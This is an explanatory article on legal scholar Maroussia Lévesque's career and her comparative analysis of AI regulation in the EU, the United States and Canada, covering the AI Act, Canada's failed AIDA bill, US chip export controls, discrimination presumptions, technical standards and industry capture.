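# Maroussia Lévesque on International Approaches to AI Regulation

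## Lévesque's work in diplomacy and law, and the kinds of rules she compares

Maroussia Lévesque is a Canadian legal scholar who studies how governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI). She worked on AI policy in Canada's foreign ministry for two years, later did a doctorate at Harvard Law School, and joined Queen's University in Ontario as an assistant professor in July 2026. According to her contributor page at Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, her subjects are European, American and Canadian AI regulation, the role of technical standards (specifications that experts in a standards body agree on), and the problems that hard-to-interpret AI systems pose for the rule of law.

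Most of the rules she compares are recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The act sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is and adds duties for general-purpose models. Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, but the bill died in January 2025. Lévesque has therefore often commented on drafts, so the date of a remark can be important for understanding it.

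### From the foreign ministry to Queen's

Lévesque studied computation arts and then law, and clerked for the Chief Justice of the Quebec Court of Appeal. She became a policy analyst at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, in 2018 and a senior policy analyst in 2019. According to her most recent CV, she drafted the department's AI foreign policy and strategy, led consultations with other departments and outside groups, advised policymakers on what AI meant for foreign policy, and supported Canada's 2018 G7 presidency on AI matters. In an earlier CV, she also mentions meetings with the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights.

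These entries show what she worked on but not what she argued. An analyst's draft passes through supervisors, other departments and ministers, and she may have drafted positions that she disagreed with. Her Queen's Law profile describes her job at the ministry in grander terms ("led AI and human rights work"), but it doesn't reveal her views either. The talks she gave at the time are only slightly more informative. Her February 2023 CV (Lévesque, 2023) lists two from 2018, one titled "AI and Human Rights: Towards a Canadian Policy", which suggests that human rights were part of her approach from the start. But Canadian public servants owe the government a duty of loyalty, so a talk by a serving analyst is weak evidence of personal opinion.

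In 2020 she worked as a consultant for the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts that Canada and France had promoted. She helped to start its working groups, including those on responsible AI and the pandemic response, and drafted calls for research proposals. She also coordinated with the AI observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to her September 2025 CV (Lévesque, 2025). The partnership had no power to make binding rules, but the work gave her direct experience of setting up such a body, which is relevant to her later recommendation that states share the work of governance.

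From 2021 to 2023 she designed and co-taught a three-day course on the geopolitics of new technologies at the Canadian Foreign Service Institute, which trains diplomats. It ran six times in collaboration with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank where she is a senior fellow.

Her work on European law began in earnest in the summer of 2022, as a research fellow at Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab in London. She researched the AI Act to inform Amnesty's advocacy, though the campaign positions were Amnesty's own. The Act was then still a proposal, so her research did not assess the law the EU eventually adopted. The European Commission's original 2021 text, for example, had no chapter on general-purpose models.

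In spring 2025 she taught a seminar at Harvard with Martha Minow, a law professor and her main doctoral supervisor. The course description, Harvard Law School's *Comparative AI Governance*, sets out the questions that run through the rest of her work: whether companies can be trusted to assess their own compliance, what role technical standards should play in turning broad legal requirements into practice, and which regulator should monitor and enforce the rules. The seminar also covered the tension between using industry's expertise and being captured by industry, and the tension between respecting domestic values and keeping rules compatible enough for companies to compete globally. The description doesn't answer these questions, and Minow shared the course, so it is better evidence of which questions Lévesque considers important than of her conclusions.

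She finished her doctorate in 2026 with a dissertation on polycentric governance (governance by several partly independent centres of authority), with states in the central role. When she moved to Queen's, she told Queen's Law that power dynamics in the AI industry "shape the rules long before law catches up". This view helps to explain why she keeps returning to who writes the rules and who checks compliance in her comparisons.

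### Four kinds of rule

Lawyers commonly distinguish binding domestic law, treaties, soft law and technical standards, which differ in who makes them, whom they bind and what happens when someone breaks them. Lévesque did not devise this division, but her work has touched all four.

Binding domestic law comes from a legislature and applies to everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can penalize those who break it. The AI Act counts as domestic law even though 27 countries share it, because it applies directly in each of them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it together. Article 55 applies to companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". As the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, these companies must track serious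 incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The institute argues that the reporting duty depends on a single definition and that its scope is uncertain. It recommends a broader reading, along with stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

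A treaty is an agreement between states, or between states and organisations such as the EU. It binds only those that formally consent, usually by ratifying it after they sign. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, hosted the negotiation of a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in 2024. Canada signed on 11 February 2025, but the Dutch Treaty Database still showed no Canadian ratification in mid-2026. Under general treaty law, a state that has signed but not ratified must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it doesn't yet have to meet the treaty's obligations. The convention binds no one until it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to a notice that the organisation's Secretary General, Alain Berset, published when Canada and Japan signed.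 If a party breaks its commitments, no international court can fine it under the convention, but the other parties can raise the matter in their joint conference or negotiate. The convention affects companies only through what their own governments do to carry it out.

Soft law consists of principles, codes and declarations that guide conduct without legal force. The best-known example is the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and addressed both to states and to organisations that develop or use AI. They call for qualities such as transparency, security and accountability. According to Innovating Canada, a Canadian business publication, Canada and France were instrumental in developing them. A government that ignores the principles faces criticism and unflattering comparisons with its peers, but no legal penalty. Soft law can later become binding, however. The AI Act's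 definition of an "AI system" closely follows the OECD's, so language first written as a recommendation now partly determines who can be fined.

Engineers, companies and other specialists usually write technical standards through a standards body. Lévesque contributed to a standard on algorithmic bias from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association. The standard includes criteria for choosing the data used to check a system for bias, and guidance on setting and communicating the limits within which a system has been shown to work (IEEE, 2024). This guidance is useful because systems are often tested for one purpose or population and then used for another. According to the working group's IEEE page, the standard centres on a "Bias Profile", which is meant to separate bias that usefully guides a system's decisions from bias that worsens inequality.

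This standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, though a company that departs from it may lose a customer who asked for compliance. Some laws give standards a formal role. Under the AI Act, for example, a company that follows certain officially recognised European standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The people who write those standards therefore have a good deal of influence over what the law requires in practice.

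Lévesque's CVs date her work on the IEEE standard to either 2018–20 or 2019–20, and one describes her as a participant in the legal section. The standard came out in January 2025 after seven years of work, according to Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published*. She had left the project years before, so the final text can't be taken as her opinion. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard research centre where she is an affiliate, does say she sees standards as a way "to bridge the gap between principles and implementation".

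### What she has published

Lévesque's published record on international regulation is small, and its parts differ in how much they can support.

Lévesque's longest published work is in law reviews. *Analog Privilege* (2024) describes how elites avoid AI systems that everyone else has to deal with. In American child welfare services, for example, predictive systems flag poor families who use publicly funded mental health care but miss families who pay private therapists. She also looks at legal services and at content moderation on social media. The article is much more useful for understanding whom she thinks regulation fails to protect than for comparing regulatory models, and she leaves polycentric governance to future research. *Smoke and Mirrors?* (2025) is closer to the subject because in it she asks who controls AI regulation. The Berkman Klein Center's summary groups her proposals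 there under stronger public sector capacity, better use of private expertise, and a broader view of the policy options. A third paper, on full-stack regulation (regulation considered across every layer of AI, from chips to applications), was still under peer review in July 2026, so its argument may change.

Her 2021 policy paper for CIGI, *Scoping AI Governance*, is more practical. She argues that policymakers should take the leading role and combine many regulatory tools, since each has weaknesses that others can cover. The paper also contains a small example of her comparative method, in which she takes a specific rule of evidence from one legal system and considers how it could work elsewhere. People who suspect an AI system of discrimination often can't prove it, because the company holds the evidence and can invoke trade secrets. Lévesque cites a European Commission suggestion that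 a court may infer discrimination when the accused party fails to disclose documents. She proposes something similar for AI. If a company refuses to provide a legible algorithm, the law could presume discrimination until the company shows otherwise.

She has also written briefs for public bodies, including one on AIDA for a House of Commons committee and one for a federal consultation on AI, both dated 2024 on her CV. With five other individuals and three organisations, she signed a set of AIDA recommendations published by OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group. Another signatory, the communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey, added that he was signing "reluctantly" because of flaws in the consultation. Her signature shows that she supported the recommendations as a whole, but not that she supported each one equally or helped draft them.

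The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to her co-written opinion pieces. In *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government* (2023), she and the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau warned that AIDA would make the responsible minister "the de facto judge, jury and executioner". She also wrote a 2025 *Guardian* article on American regulation with Sacha Alanoca. Both writers stand behind these pieces, so it is fair to attribute the arguments to Lévesque if her co-author is also credited.

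The most useful source for her views on Canada's position between Europe and the United States is *Canada's Post-Election Outlook On Tech Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025), a June 2025 podcast interview with her and two other Canadian experts. She speaks plainly there about the AI Act, AIDA, technical standards and human rights, but she sometimes tries out a position without adopting it. For instance, she says she is playing devil's advocate before suggesting that rushing a bill may be better than doing nothing. She also calls her hopes for Canadian industrial policy a best-case scenario, and later agrees with another guest that Canada has to be pragmatic about its dependence on American trade.

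No title on her July 2026 publication list mentions the Framework Convention or the OECD AI Principles. Readers have to infer her opinion of either from what she has written about other rules, and she might not agree with what they infer.

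## How the EU, the United States and Canada regulate AI

In October 2025, Lévesque and Sacha Alanoca, another researcher on AI regulation, argued in *The Guardian* that the United States does regulate AI, though not in the way people expect. Lévesque thinks people misjudge the United States when they rank it as the most permissive of the three jurisdictions, as they often do, with the EU as the strictest and Canada somewhere in between.

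### The United States

The Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t be fooled. The US is regulating AI*, a short summary of the article, reports that the two writers call American deregulation a misconception. They argue that, despite Washington's free-market language, the Biden and Trump governments have both done a great deal to shape AI systems "in their own way". They also want more transparency towards the public.

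Whether they are right depends on what counts as regulation. If only a general AI statute like Europe's counts, the US had no AI regulation when they wrote. The answer changes if regulation also includes government rules on the parts that go into an AI system. Full-stack regulation, the subject of Lévesque's unpublished paper, is based on this broader meaning. Each layer of the stack depends on the one below, with chips and data centres near the bottom and applications such as chatbots or hiring tools at the top. A government can leave applications mostly alone while tightly controlling chips and data centres.

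The Guardian argument depends on two premises. The first, which is partly a matter of definition, is that a binding rule on chips or models counts as AI regulation even when its stated purpose is national security. The second, which is easy to check, is that American governments have made such rules and that the rules affect what companies can build and sell.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for sending the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It tightened these export controls a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips for the Chinese market that stayed just within the original limits. Export controls restrict sending goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or persons. They bind private companies, and a wilful violation is a crime.

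The department went much further in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its "diffusion rule" would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. The rule gave Canada and 17 other allies broad exceptions, capped sales to most other countries, and kept China and Russia largely shut out. Companies would also have needed a licence to export the weights (learned numbers) of an unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

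The older chip controls stayed in force. In January 2026 the department relaxed them somewhat and began to consider Chinese orders for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. These controls support Lévesque and Alanoca on chips, because both administrations have decided what companies may sell and to whom. The diffusion rule is weaker evidence for them, since the government dropped it before most of it applied.

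Both presidents have also targeted AI models more directly. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. In July 2025, however, he ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order applies only to government purchases, but it gives companies that want federal contracts a reason to change their models.

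US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). The two legal scholars complain that the media call all these bills "AI legislation", although they cover problems as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems. The word "regulation" can be just as unclear when it covers both a chip licence and a ban on discrimination.

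People who say that the US doesn't regulate AI often mean that it doesn't protect people such as a job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool or a patient who relies on an unsafe medical app. Export controls don't address this objection, because they restrict who may buy chips and do nothing for the applicant or the patient.

Lévesque and Alanoca's argument allows for part of this objection. As the Berkman Klein Center reports it, their claim is about how much the government shapes AI, not about whom it protects. The phrase "in their own way" also suggests that the two administrations had aims of their own. And the call for more transparency would make little sense if they thought the public was already well served. But none of this answers the objection. The argument shows that Washington is willing to use power over AI companies, which is useful to know when officials call regulation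 impractical or un-American. Existing civil rights law, consumer law and the states' new laws are better evidence than export controls of whether that power protects anyone.

In *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a more formal comparison written without Lévesque, Alanoca and colleagues build their own taxonomy of AI regulation and apply it to five instruments: the AI Act, Biden's order, AIDA, a set of Chinese rules on generative AI, and a Brazilian bill. They cite Lévesque's work several times. They leave out soft law because people who mistake a voluntary guideline for a law may trust products that no law makes safe. They compare the instruments on eleven metrics, such as who enforces the rules, what the penalties are, and whether the rules apply before or after harm occurs.

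One metric, which is close to Lévesque's layers, separates rules about a technology, such as powerful models, from rules about an application, such as social scoring. Alanoca and colleagues find that the US and China focus on technology, while the EU, Canada and Brazil started with applications and added general-purpose models later. This fits the Guardian argument well. On another metric, the maturity of digital law in general, they rank the US last of the five because it has no comprehensive federal rules for new technologies and relies on older laws for particular sectors.

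Alanoca has co-written both that the US shapes AI heavily and that its digital law is the least developed of the five. Both can be true, because a government can act forcefully on a few layers and leave large gaps elsewhere. The taxonomy can't be used to judge how much weight the chip controls deserve, because its only US entry is an executive order that Trump revoked before the paper came out.

### The European Union

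The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*. The act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. The next level down is high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan. Companies that make high-risk systems have to manage the risks, document how the systems work, and make human oversight possible. Systems with limited risk have to meet transparency requirements. For example, a chatbot's users should know that they are talking to a machine. The remaining systems have no new obligations.

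The EU's rules have a separate chapter for general-purpose models, where duties depend on what a model can do rather than how someone uses it. The EU therefore regulates at least two layers of the stack, and a single product can involve both.

Much of this is not yet in effect. In 2026, the EU amended the act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service last updated in October 2026.

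| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement of the rules already in effect |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; a transparency duty for certain older systems that generate content |
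| 2 August 2027 | Every member state should have a "sandbox" where companies can test AI under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that already have EU safety rules |

The European Parliament attributes the delay to two main causes. The standards bodies responsible for turning the high-risk requirements into technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first one only in October 2026. Member states were also slow to set up their part of the system. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, updated after the omnibus came out, reports that several countries had still not appointed the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems.

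This second cause relates to the concern, which Alanoca and colleagues trace partly to Lévesque's earlier work, that countries will interpret the act differently and have unequal capacity to enforce it. A company can't know how strict its national regulator will be if that regulator doesn't exist yet. It is too early to say that enforcement will be uneven, but the slow start makes the concern more plausible than it was in 2024.

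### Canada

A 2026 article in Just Security, an online law and policy forum, makes an argument similar to Lévesque's. It argues that whether a country has a comprehensive AI statute is a poor guide to how it governs AI, and that how the government uses its power over AI and whether the law limits that power are more revealing. Lévesque raised the issue of legal limits on that power in 2023, when she and Florian Martin-Bariteau criticised AIDA.

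AIDA was meant to make companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with penalties for those that didn't. The original bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, as Scassa (2023) noted in *Regulating AI in Canada*. In Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau's view, as summarised by Competition Policy International, undefined terms like this one left companies unsure what they would have to do and Canadians unsure what protection they would get. The government would fill in the gaps with limited democratic oversight, since regulations don't need a vote in Parliament.

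They also objected to how the bill would be enforced. The industry minister, who was also responsible for promoting Canada's AI industry, could choose a senior official from the minister's own department as AI and Data Commissioner to help enforce the act. Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau wanted regulators with enough money and expert staff to do the job. The Berkman Klein Center quotes their call for "independent regulators insulated from the political whims of the government of the day". They overstated the minister's role when they wrote that the minister would be "writing the playbook", since the bill let the cabinet make many of the regulations and the minister alone make only some. This barely affects their main point, because the cabinet is also part of the executive.

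The government's approach is defensible because AI changes quickly and Parliament amends statutes slowly. A framework law that states general duties and leaves the details to regulations is easier to keep up to date. Scassa records that the bill's supporters wanted it to be "agile". Policy Options, a Canadian public affairs magazine, reported that the rules would take at least two years to develop, and that the government intended to consult the public and publish drafts while they were being developed. Some independent experts also thought the bill was worth saving. In testimony to the House of Commons industry committee, available on openparliament.ca, the law professor Jennifer Quaid supported it as an important step that needed clarification.

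This is a good answer to the complaint about later regulations, at least if the consultation is real. But it doesn't address the complaint about independence, because Parliament could have left the details to regulations and still given enforcement to someone outside the minister's department.

By late 2023 the government had partly accepted the first complaint. The minister proposed amendments that listed classes of high-impact use, including hiring, and added duties for general-purpose systems. But the amended text still repeatedly required companies to act "in accordance with the regulations", and the commissioner remained part of the department.

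The March 2024 recommendations that Lévesque signed respond to this amended version. Balsillie, Clement and colleagues (2024), in *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, preferred to remove AIDA from the larger bill and redraft it after a proper public consultation, particularly with Indigenous peoples. If the committee insisted on going ahead, they wanted several repairs:

- The commissioner would become an independent officer of Parliament with a seven-year term, whom both houses would have to approve. Members of the public could send the commissioner complaints.
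- A parliamentary committee would review the act within a year and then every three years. If it found deficiencies, the minister would have 90 days to present a plan to fix them.
- The act would cover commercial AI products that the military and the intelligence agencies use, which the bill exempted.

They also listed an outright ban on unacceptable uses, like the AI Act's, among the issues their amendments left open. The regular reviews are based on the government's premise that AI law has to change often, but they give Parliament more control over the changes. The 2024 brief listed on Lévesque's CV may be a separate document, so the package may not contain everything she told the committee.

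AIDA never reached a final vote. It died with all other unfinished government bills when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, "without producing a single enforceable rule" (Stevenson and da Mota, *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*). The end of the session only partly explains the bill's failure, because it had already been before Parliament for two and a half years. Brandusescu and Sieber, in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, blame the delay on a series of missed opportunities and point out that the government had closely tied the bill to economic development.

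It is hard to say whether the critics helped stop the bill. Lévesque signed the package criticising the government's "ill-advised rush" to legislate, but in the 2025 podcast she argued, as devil's advocate, that a rushed bill was better than none. She may not have changed her mind, but her remark acknowledges the risk, barely discussed in the package, that a government told to start again may not do so.

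### A hiring system under three sets of rules

Suppose a company in Toronto uses an American developer's large language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. An Ontario employer uses the tool, and the company also sells it to employers in Germany. Lévesque hasn't discussed this case, but it is a useful test of her point that regulation can happen at any layer.

American law has the most effect at the bottom of the AI stack. Export controls affect where the developer can build data centres with advanced chips, and a rule on model weights could affect where it can store the model. None of these rules concerns whether the tool ranks people fairly. Because Canada is a close ally, the Toronto company would probably notice little effect, but a change in US policy could suddenly disrupt its product.

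The US has laws that apply to AI in hiring, but they mostly protect people who apply for jobs in the US, so an applicant in Toronto can't rely on them. Alanoca and colleagues describe how federal agencies have applied older statutes to AI. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, issued guidance on how hiring software could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. A later administration can withdraw such guidance, but the statute would still apply. Some local governments have gone further, and New York City began requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools in 2023.

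The EU's rules would apply to both the American developer and the Toronto company, because the AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system or model on the EU market. Since August 2025, the developer has had to give certain technical information to companies that build on its model, though it has more time for models that were already on sale. The Toronto company, as the provider of a high-risk system, would have to test the tool, examine its data for bias, document it in detail and design it so that a person can oversee it. Providers of hiring tools usually check their own compliance, without an outside auditor. The German employer would also have duties, such as telling applicants that it uses the system.

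These high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. Until then, a German applicant must rely mainly on Europe's existing equality and data protection laws. But the ban on emotion recognition at work already applies, so the company should not add a feature that scores how enthusiastic candidates look in a video interview. The Ontario employer could also come under the act if it used the tool's rankings to fill a job in its Berlin office.

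In Canada, the employer must obey human rights law, which prohibits discrimination in hiring whether a person or a program ranks the applicants. But this law mostly works after discrimination has happened, and a rejected applicant may never learn that an AI system was involved. Some provinces have started to address this. Since January 2026, Ontario has required larger employers to disclose in public job advertisements that they use AI to screen applicants. Quebec requires businesses to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated, and to explain the main reasons on request. Another witness in the AIDA hearings (also on openparliament.ca) asked for a law that would assign responsibility along the whole AI value chain. Canadian law doesn't clearly assign responsibility to the Toronto company or its American supplier, so the employer is the easiest target for a complaint.

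With the 2023 amendments, AIDA would have affected the company more than the employer. The company would have had to assess the tool's likely harms and test its safeguards before selling it, much as in the EU. An applicant would have gained less, because the bill included no formal way for the public to complain to the commissioner.

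## Human rights, technical standards and international agreements

A rejected applicant like the one in the hiring example already has a legal right to equal treatment in Canada and the EU. But she usually lacks proof, because the evidence is inside a system she can't examine. In *Scoping AI Governance*, her 2021 paper for CIGI, Lévesque argues that governments should strengthen the procedures people need to enforce their right to equality, because the prospect of losing in court can deter companies from causing harm.

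### A presumption of discrimination

Lévesque distinguishes two problems that lead people to call an AI system a "black box", meaning that they can't see how it reaches its results. The first is trade secrecy. The law protects valuable technology from competitors, and the same protection can excuse witnesses from revealing in court how a system works. The second is technical complexity. A deep-learning model passes data through layers of units that each make a small calculation, and with millions of calculations nobody can give a simple causal account of one result. Some researchers build tools that try to explain a model's behaviour afterwards, but in 2021 she considered that field too young to rely on.

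Her remedy is the presumption of discrimination described earlier, which appears in a part of the paper called *Redress*. It would apply when a company refuses to provide a legible algorithm, meaning one that people can understand, and the company could rebut it with evidence. Lévesque spends only a few sentences on the idea and doesn't draft a rule. For a job applicant, it might work like this:

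1. A qualified 55-year-old woman learns that an AI tool ranked her CV too low for an interview. Normally she would need facts that point to discrimination, such as a pattern of rejected older women, and a single applicant rarely has them.
2. She asks what the tool measured and how it weighed her application.
3. The company refuses because the method is a trade secret.
4. The court presumes discrimination, and the company now has to disprove it.

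The company could answer in several ways. It could explain the tool after all, perhaps under a court order that keeps the details confidential. It could show that she lacked a licence the job required, or that the criterion that excluded her was a genuine requirement of the work. It could also offer statistics showing that the tool treats older women fairly.

Statistics might not settle whether a system is fair. Lévesque describes a dispute over an American system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Critics found that it overestimated the risk for Black offenders and underestimated it for white ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both sides could be right, because the groups had different recorded rearrest rates, which partly reflect how police treat each group. Lévesque calls the defenders' measure regressive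 and prefers measures that select the same share of qualified people from each group, but she doesn't want to impose one measure everywhere. A judge would still have to decide which kind of fairness a company needed to prove.

The EU's Court of Justice has accepted weaker versions of the presumption. In *Danfoss* (1989), it required an employer with a completely opaque pay system to prove that the system was fair, once a worker had shown that women earned less on average. In *Meister* (2012), it held that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination. Lévesque's version goes further because the refusal alone could be enough to establish the presumption.

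It is less clear how her rule would treat complexity. Lévesque first describes a company that refuses to explain its system, but then refers to a presumption "for opaque systems", which would include models that no one can explain. Since a company can't disclose an explanation that doesn't exist, the presumption would push companies towards simpler models. She would probably welcome this, since she also proposes tax breaks for interpretable, open-source models and cites research that they often perform just as well. That research is less applicable to tools built on large language models, which have no simple equivalent. A fairer rule for these tools might let a company rebut the presumption by thoroughly testing their results.

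In 2022 the European Commission proposed a related rule in its draft AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume a company was at fault if it disobeyed an order to disclose evidence. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, as Grozdanovski (2025) notes in *Non-discrimination law, the GDPR, the AI act*, a study of how people can learn about algorithmic discrimination before a trial. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, include a similar presumption. But those rules compensate people for harm such as injury and property damage, so they wouldn't help the applicant.

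### Why one instrument isn't enough

Lévesque doesn't expect lawsuits alone to solve the problem, because they put the burden on individuals, and the harm is often spread so thinly that no individual has much reason to sue. She suggests making class actions easier, funding public interest litigation and protecting whistleblowers. Her example of rewarding insiders is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of fines above $1 million.

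Data protection law also misses some harms, because an emotion recognition system can draw intimate conclusions about people without identifying them. It can hinder equality as well, because a company that is barred from collecting data on race will struggle to check whether its tool disadvantages a racial group. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act included an exception that let companies process sensitive data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems. Lévesque presents the exception as a good example of using a rule at one layer of AI to correct a rule at another.

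She also discusses combining certification with liability. A person harmed by an AI system that an agency had certified would have to prove that the company was negligent. If the company had skipped certification, it would be liable even without fault. Companies would then have a reason to seek certification before any accident happened.

In her conclusion, Lévesque compares this approach to the "Swiss cheese" model of protection against COVID-19, in which each layer has holes but several layers together stop more infections. The comparison works only if the holes are in different places. If a regulator, a court and a certifier all rely on the same company's test results, all three can miss a flaw in those results. Lévesque warns that instruments can interfere with one another and that policymakers have to consider how they interact.

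Critics of this much regulation say it slows innovation. Lévesque takes some of their evidence seriously, including the more than 1,000 American news sites that blocked European readers rather than risk fines under EU data protection law. But she replies that clear rules also help companies, because they can develop a product knowing what it must comply with. She rejects the idea of a race with China more firmly, calling it a contest that "rights-conscious democracies will inevitably lose". She worries that countries in a race will accept uncertain harms to the public in order to be first.

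### When companies help write the rules

Lévesque is more ambivalent about co-regulation, in which public authorities and industry make rules together, than about any other instrument. According to Grace Wright's 2022 summary of *Scoping AI Governance* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, co-regulation includes negotiated rule-making and technical standards that reflect best practice. It is attractive because companies understand their systems better than most regulators do. It also fits Lévesque's broader proposal, borrowed from constitutional law, that several interests should check one another so that industry does not set the direction of AI alone.

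She warns of legal endogeneity, in which an organisation shapes the meaning of the law that applies to it. Sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues developed the idea by studying American employers. Many had responded to vague civil rights laws by setting up internal grievance procedures, which courts gradually came to treat as evidence of compliance.

Suppose a law requires hiring tools to have "appropriate" safeguards against bias, and a committee made up mostly of software companies writes a standard that defines those safeguards as one annual test. Companies run the test on their own products, and regulators accept the results. The companies have then decided what the law means without breaking it. In *Scoping AI Governance*, Lévesque warns that outsiders find this influence hard to challenge because they assume that public officials had a real say. As a result, co-regulation can strengthen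 the private power it was meant to limit.

She still thinks co-regulation can work if governments implement it properly, though she is vague about what that involves. Her reasoning suggests that officials need the expertise to reject a weak standard, that people affected by the technology need a real role in drafting it, and that courts must be free to find discrimination even when a company has passed the test.

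Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, are more optimistic. Drawing on the success of standards for earlier digital technologies, they argue that voluntary standards, developed through open processes with many kinds of participants, are the most promising "second-best" option when practical constraints rule out ideal governance. Their argument is strong for technical compatibility, because companies quickly notice if their products don't work together, but weaker for discrimination, because a bias standard can suit every company on the committee and still fail to protect applicants.

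Lévesque returned to industry influence in "Smoke and Mirrors?". The Berkman Klein Center lists stronger public sector capacity and better use of private expertise among its remedies, and her 2021 paper gives more concrete examples of what these could involve. She writes that junior and mid-level public servants tend to change posts about every two years, so they rarely build deep expertise. Governments could help graduates repay student loans in return for two years of service, or borrow experts from companies under confidentiality agreements. She warns that borrowed staff could end up serving industry from inside government.

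Balsillie Papers' *Exploring the Influence of Big Tech Lobbying on Canadian Tech Policy* describes how Build Canada, a group funded by major Canadian companies, successfully pushed for 50 corporate leaders to take government roles. Such appointments could give the government expertise it lacks, but they also risk giving companies more influence over their own regulation.

The largest recent study of the problem, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 ways companies can capture regulation, meaning steer it to benefit themselves at the public's expense. It found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and attempts to evade or reinterpret existing laws. The most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national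 interest requires a lighter touch.

These numbers show that journalists report many kinds of corporate influence, but not how often the influence succeeds. Birhane and colleagues say they didn't try to measure the extent of capture. One of their examples is more relevant to Lévesque's concern than the totals. Companies took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps providers show that they comply with the AI Act. Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections were optional. This is close to what Lévesque feared from co-regulation, although the timing alone can't prove that companies caused the changes.

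*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies' own privacy tools, bias controls and alignment techniques, like written rules, work as a form of legal influence. If a regulator accepts such a tool as the answer to a legal problem, the company that designed it has helped to define the problem.

### States at the centre of the web

Lévesque's dissertation, *AI Governance: Towards a Polycentric Model*, develops these concerns into a general model. In the abstract, on Harvard Law School's *Maroussia Lévesque* page, she describes current AI governance as "siloed, duplicated and inefficiently allocated". She pictures a better system as a spiderweb, with states at the centre arbitrating among many interests. Companies, standards bodies, courts and civil society groups would keep a role, but governments would be responsible for the public good.

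Lévesque uses the word "polycentric" in an unusual way. Vincent Ostrom and colleagues, who popularised the term in political science in 1961, applied it to metropolitan areas with many formally independent centres of decision-making. Lévesque's model also has many centres, but the state has a greater role than the others.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, come closer to the traditional meaning. They compare international AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body, and argue against consolidating it under a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their view, overlapping efforts create natural experiments and keep the system working when one forum fails. They admit the result can look confusing or incoherent, and that the internet's loose governance left security and privacy problems for others to fix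 later.

A more serious objection is that having many centres makes it unclear who is responsible. In the hiring example, the Toronto company could say that it followed a standard, the standards body that its standard was voluntary, and the regulator that it relied on a certificate. Each would have done its part, but the applicant would have no one to hold responsible. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* reports an argument that well-connected instruments can remain coherent without becoming identical. This answers the objection only in part, because coherent instruments can still leave no one responsible for a particular decision.

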